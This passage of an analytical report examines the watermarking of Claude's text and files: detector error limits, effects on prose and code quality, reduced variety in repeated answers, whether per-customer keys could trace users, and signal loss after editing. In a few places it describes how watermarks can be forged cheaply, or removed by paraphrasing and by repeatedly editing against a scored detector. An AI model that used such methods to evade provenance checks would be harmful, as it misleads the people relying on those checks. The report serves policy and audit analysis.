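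Edwards expects lawyers to argue about watermarks whichever way suits their clients, before judges who often have neither the training nor the budget for forensic evidence. She compares a watermark to a car's registration, which identifies the keeper but not necessarily the person driving when an accident happened. Such shortcuts are useful to courts but can do harm when people read too much into them. She also fears that online platforms will come to treat a mark, or a missing one, as a sign that content is unlawful or untrue. According to a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which she cites, no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark.

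The lawyer Marcus Burnside calls the mark "a compliance artifact, not a provenance tool", because it can appear on text that Claude only proofread and be missing from text Claude wrote. That is a fair warning to anyone judging a single essay, but it is too harsh as a general verdict, because even an imperfect detector could serve Susser's purpose of measuring how much AI text is in circulation.

The watermark can't show that a human reviewed a text either. Barnes & Thornburg therefore advise companies that rely on the AI Act's exemption for human review to document the review.

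### A detector with two error limits

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, proposed a more detailed design in October. They work in the economics and law departments of Argentina's Universidad Nacional del Sur. Their detector would report whether a text contains evidence of a particular provider's watermark, or that the result is inconclusive.

They set separate limits for false attribution, which is finding the watermark in a text that doesn't carry it, and false exclusion, which is ruling it out in a text that does. In their demonstration they allow 1 per cent false attribution and 10 per cent false exclusion, because a wrongly accused writer usually suffers more than a reader who misses a watermark.

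The provider first collects marked and unmarked texts whose origin it knows from its own records. They should resemble the disputed text in language, subject, length and amount of editing. If the disputed text has a score of s, the detector calculates

p₀ = (1 + unmarked texts scoring s or higher) / (1 + all unmarked texts)

p₁ = (1 + marked texts scoring s or lower) / (1 + all marked texts)

A small p₀ means the score would be unusually high for unmarked text, and a small p₁ means it would be unusually low for marked text. The detector rules out "unmarked" if p₀ is at most 1 per cent and "marked" if p₁ is at most 10 per cent. If it rules out both or neither, the result is inconclusive.

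Suppose the provider has 999 unmarked texts and 999 marked ones. If 4 unmarked texts score at least as high as a disputed essay and 300 marked ones score no higher, p₀ is 0.5 per cent and p₁ is 30.1 per cent. The detector rules out "unmarked" and reports that the evidence supports the watermark. If the counts are instead 40 and 150, p₀ is 4.1 per cent and p₁ is 15.1 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. A detector limited to yes or no would have to give a definite answer in this case without enough evidence for it.

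The limits hold only if the comparison texts resemble the disputed one. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a simple watermark with one tournament layer, and both error rates were close to the chosen limits. They then replaced about 15 per cent of the tokens in the disputed texts but still compared them with unedited texts. The detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in at least 80 per cent of the marked texts, and in some conditions in nearly all of them. A provider that tested its detector only on unedited output could make the same mistake.

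They also tested texts of 200 tokens, the length above which the Code requires a watermark. With a tenth of the tokens replaced, the detector's result supported the presence of a watermark in only 24 per cent of marked texts, and about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive. These figures come from artificial text and a much simpler watermark than Google DeepMind's 30-layer version, so they don't predict how Claude's detector performs. But they do show that a text long enough to require a watermark can be too short for a clear result.

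Delbianco and colleagues say that a detector must never present its score as the probability that AI wrote a text. Anthropic comes close to this when it says one can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". Suppose 100 out of 10,000 essays carry the watermark, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the marked essays and 1 per cent of the others. It flags 90 marked essays and 99 unmarked ones, so a flagged essay is slightly more likely to be unmarked than marked. The probability depends on what share of all the essays were marked, which can't be determined from one essay.

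### The certificate and the signed report

Under the proposal, a provider would draw up a certificate before releasing a model. It would list the versions of the model, watermark and detector, and the languages, text lengths and edits the provider had tested, with the error rates for each. It would also have to list failures and untested conditions. An independent assessor could see confidential material, while the keys would stay secret. Any important change to the model or detector would require new calibration.

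Each detection result would come as a signed report with the score, p₀ and p₁, and a statement of whether the text fell within the tested conditions. The Code already requires signatories to offer a signed result for download, but it need only contain a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector and a time-stamp, which prove which text someone checked and when. The longer report would give an accused writer something to challenge.

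Delbianco and colleagues admit that providers may have little incentive to cooperate. The Code makes an exception for unreliable text detectors, so a company that wants to keep its detector private has a reason not to improve it. Published certificates would at least let outsiders see a lack of progress.

### Whether openness would help forgers

One reply to these proposals is that secrecy protects the watermark. Forgery is a serious risk, because someone could put Claude's watermark on another person's writing. United Nations University cites research from ETH Zurich, presented in 2024, showing that an attacker could learn enough from a marked model's public interface to forge its watermark on human text. The attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time and cost less than $50. The researchers attacked other schemes, so the figures may not apply to Claude.

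Nemecek and colleagues answer that the settings reveal nothing about the key. They add that publishing the settings would not make removal easier, because the methods that work, such as paraphrasing, don't use them. Their argument is convincing for removal but doesn't address forgery. A forger has to learn which words the key makes more likely after which contexts, and knowing the context length would save effort. Desyatirikov tried to determine Claude's context length from outside and found only a tentative upper limit of 14 tokens.

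Matched outputs carry less risk, since Anthropic could generate them with a key it uses nowhere else. A detector that shows its score is more dangerous, because someone could keep editing a text and checking the score until the watermark disappeared or the detector flagged a forged one. The Code encourages providers to limit queries for such reasons. The risk of abuse justifies restricting a scored detector to approved testers, and perhaps keeping the context length confidential, but it is a poor reason to withhold matched outputs.

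### Costs and existing supervision

Audits also cost money. A full certificate covering the EU's 24 official languages, four text lengths, three kinds of writing and three levels of editing would need 864 sets of comparison texts. With 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts in each set, as in the simulation, that makes 864,000 texts. This is a heavy burden for a small company but manageable for Anthropic, given that Google DeepMind compared about 20 million responses. Small companies that build on Claude would not have to repeat the work, because the Code lets them rely on tests by the model's provider.

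The strongest reply is that the Code by Bontcheva and colleagues already provides for supervision. Signatories will give the authorities their compliance documents and access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request. The AI Office can therefore check much that the public cannot, which Nemecek and colleagues overlook when they say nobody outside the company can verify its assurances.

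The public may learn little from an inspection, because the compliance documents need only describe the company's measures "at a high-level" and the law protects trade secrets that the authorities obtain. Signatories will act on shortcomings that outsiders report and substantiate, but substantiating them is hard without a detector. The AI Office has grounds to examine the keys because, under the Commission's guidelines, marking should not involve information about who created the content. It has much less reason to examine the quality of Claude's prose, since none of the four qualities that Article 50(2) requires concerns how well a marked answer reads.

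## Whether the watermark changes the quality of Claude's text and code

Evidence on quality has to come from the companies and outside researchers, and Gruber and Anthropic set different standards for it. Gruber won't accept the loss of "an iota" of clarity or quality, while Anthropic promises only that there is no practical impact. No experiment can satisfy Gruber, because a test on a limited number of answers can show only that any loss is smaller than some amount. An experiment could prove him right, however, if marked answers were worse than unmarked ones by more than chance explains. Anthropic needs evidence that any loss is too small to matter in the ways people use Claude.

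Defenders of the watermark start with a mathematical argument. Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, argues that if Claude prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80 per cent to 20, people will get "grey" 20 per cent of the time with or without the watermark. According to Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, Gruber replied in a follow-up post that he hoped this was true but thought it "highly unlikely". Goedecke's argument is correct for a single answer, averaged over keys, if the watermark is non-distortionary. Experiments are needed to show whether working software meets that condition, and what happens when someone asks for more than one answer.

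### Google DeepMind's tests with people

The largest test took place in the Gemini chatbot before Google adopted the watermark there. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They compared how often users pressed thumbs-up and thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher for the watermarked model and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both rates are shares of the same total, so the two differences express the same result.

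The 20 million figure is the number of responses, but only those that users rated count towards the result. If users rated one response in a hundred and three quarters of the ratings were positive, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points. That would still rule out any large loss of quality. But thumbs-down ratings can miss small losses, since few people would give one to an answer just for saying "grey" where "overcast" would have been better.

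Google DeepMind ran the test itself and published only the totals. It also used the non-distortionary setting, where equal quality follows from the design, as Nemecek and colleagues point out. The test is therefore good evidence that the software worked as intended at scale, but it doesn't show that a watermark with a stronger setting would preserve quality.

In a smaller study, Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, answered 3,000 questions with and without the watermark. Each question called for an explanation of several sentences. Human raters compared the answers on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not they counted ties, and they released the answers and ratings. Style, which Gruber and other writers care about most, was not one of the five. A rater could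 find "respiratory failure" and "cessation of breathing" equally correct and helpful and still think one is the better phrase.

### Two open models and a second unmarked run

A "not significant" result may mean that there is no difference, or that the test was too small to find one. To address this, Nemecek and colleagues decided before their experiment how large a difference they would still count as equivalent. They ran the public SynthID-Text code, in its non-distortionary setting, on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

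Each model answered each of 500 open-ended prompts three times: once with the watermark, once without it but using the same sampling seed (the number that starts the software's random choices), and once without it and using a different seed. Comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much answers to the same prompt vary without a watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues compared the answers in three ways. They measured perplexity, which expresses how predictable a text is to another language model. If that model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities q₁ to q_T, the perplexity is

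exp(−(1/T) Σ ln q_t)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model also judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, without being told which answer was watermarked. Finally, the answers were compared for similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical.

For code, both models attempted each of 364 programming problems from two standard benchmarks ten times in every version. The score was the share of programs that passed the benchmarks' tests.

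| Measure | Limit set in advance | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | ±5% | −0.3% (−2.2 to +1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to +2.3) |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed | | 0.0% (−1.9 to +2.0) | +1.5% (−1.3 to +4.3) |
| Judge's win rate for marked answers | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.501 (0.484 to 0.518) | 0.515 (0.490 to 0.540) |
| Similarity of marked and unmarked answers | | 0.946 | 0.927 |
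| Similarity of two unmarked answers | | 0.945 | 0.928 |
| Marked programs that passed | | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Difference in programs that passed | ±5 points | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.1) | −3.1 |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Every prose result stayed within the limits on both models. The similarity scores also help explain why the two sides are arguing about different things. Turning on the watermark changed an answer about as much as changing the seed did, so Gruber is right that the watermark gives him different words, but the judge did not find them worse than the words he would have got without it.

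The judge was a language model, though, and it rated most pairs as ties. A professional editor might notice differences that it missed. Perplexity can't replace an editor's judgment either, because it measures how predictable the text is, so a cliché usually scores better than a good metaphor.

### The three points on Llama

The results for code are less reassuring. Gemma wrote working programs equally often with and without the watermark, but Llama's success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, or about 113 fewer working programs over 3,640 attempts. The confidence interval for that drop excludes zero and extends just past the five-point limit. Changing the seed produced no comparable drop.

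Nemecek and colleagues estimate a loss of three points, but their interval includes losses of more than five, so their summary of "at most" three points is too generous. Under the rule they set in advance, the experiment did not show that marked and unmarked code are equivalent on Llama.

On the two models, 25 to 31 per cent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, because the model's choices were so nearly fixed that the key made no difference. All of Llama's loss must therefore come from the samples that did change, where the success rate fell by 4.1 to 4.5 points.

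A non-distortionary watermark should not lower the average at all. The drop may be due to an unlucky key. The mathematical guarantee holds on average over all keys, but any particular key favours particular tokens, and short programs contain many of the same sequences. If a key favours a bad continuation after a common line of Python, the same mistake can appear in dozens of solutions. Nemecek and colleagues probably used one set of keys throughout, in which case their confidence interval may not account for this. With a different key, Llama's score might not have dropped, or might even have risen. The drop could also come from a flaw in the software. Repeating the experiment with ten or twenty keys would help to distinguish between these explanations.

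A watermark key that happened to lower the quality of Claude's output would still matter to customers, because a company that uses one key for months exposes all of them to the same effect. Anthropic could check for this by testing a key before using it.

Uuk reports Bontcheva as saying that watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts, those under 200 tokens. In the code experiment, fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached that length, yet Gemma showed no loss of quality. Llama's drop is compatible with her view, but the experiment did not compare short programs with long ones.

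### Why green lists damaged code

The research supporting the fear that a watermark must break code is mostly about green lists, which raise the probability of about half the vocabulary at each step. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which applying such a watermark to every token reduced the share of programs that worked.

Small changes in the probability of each token can have a large effect on whether a program works. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, the model gives the right token a probability of 99.9 per cent each time, and any wrong token breaks the program. Without a watermark, the program works 82 per cent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). A green list that covers half the vocabulary, with strength δ = 2, raises the average chance of a wrong token from 0.1 to about 0.24 per cent, and the program then works only 62 per cent of the time. A two-competitor tournament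 leaves the average chance at 0.1 per cent, so the program still works 82 per cent of the time, averaged over keys.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, SWEET, applies the green list only where entropy is high. Nemecek and colleagues write that this largely restores correctness, but *PromptMark* (2026), which proposes a different code watermark, says that SWEET still "significantly degrades functional correctness". The result probably depends on the watermark's strength and the entropy cutoff.

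Newer methods have reduced the damage without removing it. *SynMark* (2026) describes a watermark that hides an eight-bit message in code and keeps the model's most probable token ranked first. The model CodeLlama solved 19.72 per cent of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark with this watermark and 21.95 per cent without it, a difference of about four problems. Hiding a message is harder than what Claude's watermark is supposed to do, so these figures don't transfer to Claude.

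Code quality also depends on more than passing tests. *PromptMark* reports that, during development, strict green lists often led to unnatural variable and function names, which made the code harder to read. Benchmark tests don't assess names. A two-competitor tournament should not make names more awkward on average, because it doesn't favour unusual tokens, but Nemecek and colleagues did not measure readability.

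Anthropic says that the watermark has a negligible effect on code "by definition", because it acts only where the choice is arbitrary. This is an overstatement, because the software works with token probabilities, which don't show whether a choice is arbitrary. The model may give a 30 per cent probability to a token that contains a bug, and the watermark will sometimes select that token, as ordinary sampling would. If Anthropic uses the non-distortionary setting, which it has not confirmed, the watermark should not select such tokens more often on average than ordinary sampling does.

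### Asking the same question twice

Even a non-distortionary watermark makes several answers to the same prompt more alike, because it uses the same key for each answer. Someone who asks twice can therefore be worse off, although a single answer is no worse on average.

In the earlier weather example with one tournament layer, the chance of "overcast" is 60, 60, 84 or 36 per cent, depending on the g-values. If someone asks twice, the same g-values apply both times, so the two answers agree on the word 58 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without the watermark.

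In general, if P_k(w) is the probability of a word under key k and p(w) is its original probability, then

average of P_k(w) = p(w), but average of P_k(w)² ≥ p(w)²

The left-hand statement is about one answer, and the right-hand statement is about the chance that two answers both contain the word. The two sides of the right-hand statement are equal only if the key doesn't change the word's probability.

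In Anthropic's Monopoly comparison, players take their dice rolls from a book of the digits of pi, opened at a random place, so two games have different rolls. The comparison leaves out that, with the watermark, the last few words in effect determine the page, so anyone who reaches the same words gets the same roll. This affects the beginning of an answer most, because the words just before it are the same each time the prompt is repeated. Once two answers differ by a word, their next few word choices depend on different numbers, and the answers can diverge further.

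According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, greater similarity among responses could lower the overall quality of a system that generates many responses and selects the best. Suppose an unmarked model solves a problem half the time. At least one of four independent attempts will succeed 94 per cent of the time, but if the watermarking key made all four identical, the figure would be 50 per cent. The success rate for real marked attempts would be somewhere in between.

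Keyvan argues that the effect also reaches ordinary users. Someone who dislikes a sentence and presses retry is more likely to get a similar one back. People who ask a question several times to see whether the answers agree may also be misled, because the answers are no longer independent and their agreement is weaker evidence. A programmer who asks Claude to try again after a failed fix could also get a similar fix back, though the error message and the new request would usually lead the model to try something else.

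Keyvan cites only one experiment, a tiny one by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant. Turrado ran SynthID-Text on an open model with the published settings and used the same prompt five times to ask for an account of a memorable seaside trip. Four watermarked answers began almost identically, with the writer's heart singing or dancing at the memory of a "quaint coastal town". Three answers generated without the watermark opened in different ways. Five answers to one prompt under one key can't establish the size of the effect, but the result matches the mathematical prediction.

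Google DeepMind's live test could hardly have detected this, because the company assigned individual queries, not users, to the marked model. If Gemini treated a retry as a new query, a user who retried would often have got the second answer from an unmarked model. The rater study compared single answers. Nemecek and colleagues collected ten programs per problem, enough to check whether marked attempts repeat the same mistakes, but they report only how often a single attempt succeeds.

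Keyvan also suggests that the effect could spread across different prompts, since any two texts that contain the same short phrase share a context. The effect should be weaker there, because the key can favour only words that are already likely, and which words are likely depends on all the preceding text, not just the last four tokens. Still, under a single key, Claude would lean towards the same continuations of common phrases for all its users, and no individual user could notice this loss of variety.

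Anthropic hasn't said whether it reduces the problem by storing contexts from earlier answers or by changing keys often, which would give the detector more keys to check. This is the best-supported objection to the watermark's effect on quality, and Anthropic's published assurances don't address it.

### The evidence on Claude itself

Anthropic does not describe the internal tests behind its assurance about quality or give any figures or sample sizes, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect the tests could have missed. Even so, Anthropic says at one point in its August explanation, without qualification, that watermarking does not affect the quality of Claude's output.

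Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the first watermarked models, runs to more than 200 pages and covers benchmarks in coding, mathematics, health care and office work. Neither its summary nor its table of contents lists a test of the watermark.

The new models beat their unmarked predecessors on most of those benchmarks, which makes a severe loss of ability unlikely if Anthropic ran the tests with the watermark on. But the comparison can't reveal a small loss. If other improvements added ten points and the watermark took away two, the card would show a gain of eight.

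Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after quality test of the older models that Anthropic began to watermark in the autumn. Complaints that a familiar model had become worse would not replace such a test, because people who know about a watermark may start to notice flaws that were always there.

### A test that could settle it

Anthropic could repeat the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues on Claude, with the watermark on, with it off, and with it off again as a control. It would need to set the limits in advance, use several keys, and generate several answers to each prompt to measure the loss of variety. It would also need to include long programming tasks, because customers use Claude for much more than the short exercises in the two benchmarks. Professional writers and editors could judge the style of the prose without knowing which version was marked.

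The required size depends on how small a loss the test should be able to find. If a share p of unmarked programs works and the test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of d, each version needs roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

independent attempts. With p at 62 per cent, a drop of three points requires about 4,100 attempts per version, one point about 37,000, and a tenth of a point about 3.7 million. Giving both versions the same problems would reduce these numbers. A test for a drop of one point is well within Anthropic's means. Gruber's iota would require an infinite number of attempts, so the two sides would first have to agree on how small a loss they are prepared to ignore.

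## Whether the mark can identify a user

In an August article, Anthropic told users who feared surveillance that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover "any information about the user, their organization, or their chats with Claude". The article's summary adds that the watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat".

The first of these statements could be literally true of a system for which the second is false. If Anthropic gave each customer a different key, each key would still be a secret number containing no information about the customer. But anyone who had the keys and a separate list of which customer has which key could trace a text to a customer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its wording with this in mind, and the company writes of "our key" in the singular, which would rule out such a system if it means exactly one key.

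The denial would be wrong only if the text carried a message that identified someone, or if Anthropic marked different customers' text with different keys and knew which key belonged to which customer.

### Hidden characters and hidden messages

Some of the suspicion goes back to the invisible characters found in ChatGPT's output in 2025. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes several that look like an ordinary space or are invisible. Nemecek and colleagues cite Rumi's article *New ChatGPT models seem to leave watermarks on text*.

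Characters of this kind could carry an account number. If the software wrote one kind of space for 0 and another for 1, twenty spaces could encode just over a million different numbers. OpenAI's explanation that the characters were a by-product of training is plausible, since typeset text contains unusual spaces and a model can learn to reproduce them. Finding the characters doesn't show why they are there. Comparing the same answer from several accounts would have been more informative, because a code for accounts would have to vary between them. Inspections of Claude's text so far are consistent with Anthropic's statement that it has no such characters.

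A statistical watermark can carry a message without hidden characters, which researchers call a multi-bit watermark. *SAEMark* (2025) proposes one and describes how they work in general. The software generates text using a key and a message of b bits, and a detector with the same key returns either the message or a rejection. Because b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ accounts, 19 bits would cover the 300,000 business customers Anthropic had in September 2025.

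The message determines which key, or which division of the vocabulary, the software uses. For a single bit, the software could use one key for 0 and another for 1, and the detector would check which fits the text better. In the simplest design, the detector must make 19 such decisions to read a 19-bit message, each based on only a nineteenth of the text. A multi-bit watermark therefore needs longer texts than one that is only present or absent.

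SynthID-Text as published is a zero-bit watermark, so it carries no message and its detector returns only a score. If Anthropic uses it in that form, there is nothing to decode. But Anthropic calls its watermark "a version of" SynthID-Text, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that leaving out a message is a design choice and a provider could include one.

### A separate key for each customer

Even a zero-bit watermark, which contains no message, can identify a customer if each customer has a separate key. Suppose a newspaper, a law firm and a university each have one. When Claude reaches "The weather today was cold and", the newspaper's key may make "overcast" more likely, the law firm's key may make "grey" more likely, and the university's may do neither. All three customers get ordinary prose.

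Now someone finds an anonymous text with 400 choices like this one. With one tournament layer, it should score about 0.62 under the key that marked it. Under any other key it should score about 0.5, because that key's g-values had no influence on the words. The standard deviation is 0.025. Whoever holds the three keys can try them one after another, with results such as these:

| Key tried | Score | Standard deviations from 0.5 |
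|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.51 | +0.4 |
| Law firm | 0.62 | +4.8 |
| University | 0.49 | −0.4 |

The text almost certainly came from the law firm's account. If the three customers shared a key, the text would score about 0.62 no matter which of them had generated it, and the holder of the key would learn only that Claude was involved.

Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) tested this in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* with twelve zero-bit watermarks, nine for text (including SynthID-Text) and three for images. They simulated up to 16 customers who used the same prompts with different keys, and attributed each output to the key with the highest score if that score passed a threshold. With 16 customers, they attributed at least 96 per cent of the outputs correctly for every watermark.

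A provider may also have several keys for reasons other than identifying users. *PromptMark*, for example, describes the same procedure as a way to tell which model produced a piece of code.

*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) argues that giving each user a separate key can't work for images, because the provider would need to know who the user was before it could pick the right key. The provider could try every key instead, but this becomes harder as the number of customers grows. With 300,000 keys and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent for each, any text would match about 3,000 customers by chance.

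To keep the chance of any false match among 300,000 customers to about 1 per cent, Anthropic would need a test that wrongly matches each key only once in 30 million tries. In the one-layer example, a text would then need about 506 word choices, instead of about 94, to have an even chance of passing under the right key. Anthropic could therefore trace a long article even among that many customers. A short email would be much harder to trace, unless an investigator had already narrowed the search to a few accounts.

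### What two customers could find out by comparing answers

Nemecek and colleagues write that no external test can tell separate keys from a shared one. This is right for a single answer, since the words look equally natural either way.

It is too strong for repeated answers, which can reveal what a key favours. Two customers could each ask the same Claude model the same question a few hundred times. In the weather example, "overcast" might come up 84 per cent of the time for one and 36 per cent for the other, a difference that a shared key would not produce. With separate keys, the two customers' frequencies would match by coincidence at three places in eight, but at ten places in a row only about once in 18,000 times.

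A clear difference would be strong evidence of separate keys, but finding none would prove little, because Anthropic could reserve separate keys for selected customers or change keys too often for a pattern to build up. The results of Desyatirikov's November audit suggest that several Claude models share keys, but they do not establish whether all customers share keys.

Separate keys could also let outsiders tell which customer a text came from. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier, without access to any keys, on texts from 16 simulated customers whose output carried Kirchenbauer's green-list watermark. With 4,000 training texts from each customer, it identified the source of 73 per cent of new texts, against 6.25 per cent for guessing. When all 16 shared a key, it did little better than guessing. The researchers expect watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities to be harder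 to learn, but haven't tested this.

Few people publish 4,000 texts that an outsider could use for training, though a company with a busy website might. False alarms are another obstacle. When used to identify one customer, the classifier flagged all 100 of that customer's texts, but also 48 of the 1,500 from other customers. If ten of 10,000 anonymous texts were the customer's, the same error rate would produce about 320 false alarms.

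### What a file credential contains

Files are much easier to check than text because anyone can open a Content Credential and see whether it records only Claude's involvement and nothing about the user, as Anthropic says. The standard and the Code determine most of the other fields. C2PA requires every standard manifest to include at least one action, which records either the creation of the file or the opening of an existing one for editing. If the file was created with content, the manifest also needs a source type, which states how that content was made. The Code requires a signature and, where the system knows the time, a time-stamp. A credential with only these fields would identify Anthropic as the signer and give a time, but would not identify the customer.

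The format can hold much more. Adobe lets people add their names and social media accounts to a credential. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Creative Studio* describes metadata that records the AI system and model, the date and time, whether the AI generated or edited the content, and a unique identifier for each use. An identifier without a name can still lead to a person if the company recorded whose use it was. Anyone who checks Claude's files should therefore look for unexplained codes as well as names, and compare files from different accounts to see which fields change.

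The Code encourages signatories to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If such information is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, it must comply with EU data protection law, and the Code recommends storing it separately in the file. Because this restriction is part of a voluntary measure, it is weaker than a ban, and most of the protection comes from data protection law.

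The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that companies can override the standard's privacy guidance, under which creators and publishers should be able to opt in. Anthropic attaches Claude's credentials automatically, which doesn't follow that guidance.

### What account records already reveal

Anthropic can often connect a file to a user without any mark. *Generated Files*, a reference page for Anthropic's Compliance API, says that the interface returns details of each file Claude has generated, including its chat, name, creation time and usually a hash of its contents. Someone with access to these records who finds an unaltered copy of a file could calculate its hash and look up the chat. That is more precise than a customer key, which would identify the account but not the conversation.

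Aremu and colleagues argue that a watermark can add to what the provider's logs reveal, because it remains in the text after the text leaves the provider. If each customer had a separate key, an authority that obtained the keys and the list of their owners for one investigation could go on tracing those customers' new texts without asking the provider again. A copy of a text on a website would also still match the customer's key after the provider had erased the original conversation.

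With a single shared key, neither problem arises. The watermark then reveals nothing about who used Claude beyond what the text already reveals, which can be a lot. If an article has a byline, a person who checks it and gets a positive result can infer that the named author probably used Claude. Anthropic's denial doesn't cover this case, because the name comes from the byline, not the watermark.

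*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes a watermark that would protect authors even from this. The scheme modifies a green-list watermark to satisfy local differential privacy by adding enough randomness to each text that no single result reveals much, while an average over many texts stays accurate. It would suit Susser's idea of measuring how much AI text is in circulation. It would be of little use to a teacher with one essay, and a provider would struggle to argue that it makes each output detectable, as Article 50(2) requires.

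### What an audit of the keys would examine

The central question in the dispute over text is how Anthropic assigns its keys. Nemecek and colleagues call for an independent auditor to establish how many keys exist, whether customers share them, how they change and who holds them. They note that auditors already examine key management in other security-critical fields.

Counting the stored keys would not be enough. Software can calculate a separate key for every customer from one master key:

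customer's key = h(master key, account number)

where h is a hash function. Anthropic would then store a single key and need no list, yet anyone with the master key and the account numbers could trace every customer's text. An auditor would therefore have to read the code that supplies the key to the watermark, and check whether an account, an organisation or a chat has any influence on it. The auditor would also have to confirm that Anthropic's servers run that code, and extend the check to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since Anthropic lists the watermark as present on their services too.

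Aremu and colleagues note that changing keys prevents long-term tracing only if the observer can't connect a customer's old key with the new one, so an auditor would also ask what records of retired keys remain. The audit would need repeating, because a software update could introduce customer keys the day after an inspection.

No published evidence suggests that Anthropic traces anyone through the watermark, and the method it adapted encodes no message. Its customers appear to share the same keys, but this is inferred from the company's wording. Anthropic could state outright that no key depends on the account, organisation or chat. This would give an auditor a definite claim to check without disclosing anything useful to a forger.

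## What can be detected after editing, proofreading or translation

A detector can find the watermark only if enough of Claude's own word choices remain in the text, however Anthropic assigns its keys. Monash Lens compares these choices to hundreds of coin tosses that all come up heads, which would suggest a loaded coin. The real signal is weaker. In the weather example, the average g-value is 0.62, which is like a coin that comes up heads 62 times in 100. A text with 400 such choices scores about 4.8 standard deviations above chance.

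Suppose someone rewrites this text until only 100 of Claude's 400 choices remain. The other 300 words average 0.5, so the score for the whole text drops to 0.53, only 1.2 standard deviations above chance. About one unmarked text in nine would score at least as high. On their own, the same 100 choices would have given 2.4, but the detector doesn't know which words they are and has to average them with the rest. If a share r of the n choices is still Claude's, the expected score in this example is

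0.24 × r × √n

standard deviations above chance. When r halves, the text has to be four times as long to give the same evidence.

A replaced word also affects the words after it, because each g-value depends on the preceding tokens as well. With a context of four tokens, a g-value keeps its signal only if five tokens in a row are intact. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if an editor replaces each token with probability d, the share that keeps its signal is

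(1 − d)⁵

Replacing a tenth of the tokens leaves 59 per cent of the signal, replacing a fifth leaves 33 per cent, and replacing two fifths leaves 8 per cent. In a simulation of a one-layer watermark, with texts of 1,600 scored tokens, the detector confirmed the watermark in 88 per cent of unedited marked texts but in only 3 per cent after two fifths of the tokens had changed. Most of the other results were inconclusive.

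The formula applies to changes scattered at random. People revising a text more often rework a whole phrase or sentence. Changes that are close together disturb fewer of the remaining g-values than scattered ones do, so an ordinary revision may damage the watermark less than the formula predicts.

### Detection rates on unedited text

Nemecek and colleagues measured detection on the answers and programs from their quality experiment with two open models. They set a separate threshold for each text length so that the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked texts.

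| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Area under the curve, prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Area under the curve, code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A value of 1 means every marked text scores higher than every unmarked one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

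At the length where the Code begins to require a watermark, this detector missed about three marked texts in five. It scored texts by the simple average of their g-values, and Claude's detector may well use a better method. But Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, which leaves less room for a watermark, and Claude is presumably much larger than either of these models. Anthropic has not published its detection rates, so it isn't clear which of these effects matters more.

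Other experiments with SynthID-Text produced very different rates, even on unedited text. The benchmark *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, later updated) reported detecting 99.8 per cent of marked texts at the same false-positive rate. Its main test used a 14-billion-parameter model to summarise the conclusions of research papers. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reported detecting only 6 of 30 marked texts.

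Tamim and Khan's result is better than it looks, because their detector labelled the 24 texts it missed "uncertain", not unmarked. It gave that label to any text scoring within 0.03 of 0.5, regardless of length, although a score of 0.52 may be weak evidence in a short message and strong evidence in a long report.

The three studies used different models, prompts and detectors, so none of their rates can be used as Claude's. The rates are more useful for comparing texts under the same conditions.

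### Short, factual and technical text

Anthropic's warnings about short and factual texts are consistent with the measurements. Nemecek and colleagues found higher detection rates for longer texts. Liang and colleagues found that every watermark they tested did notably worse on questions and answers, where technical terms and set phrases limit the model's choice of words.

Length alone is a poor guide to whether a result is reliable. Delbianco and colleagues simulated two kinds of text, one with less choice of tokens and about half as much signal per token. Both had 1,600 scored tokens, 15 per cent of which had been replaced. About 5 per cent of results were inconclusive for the text with more choice, and 52 per cent for the text with less. A personal essay and a chemistry report of the same length could differ in the same way.

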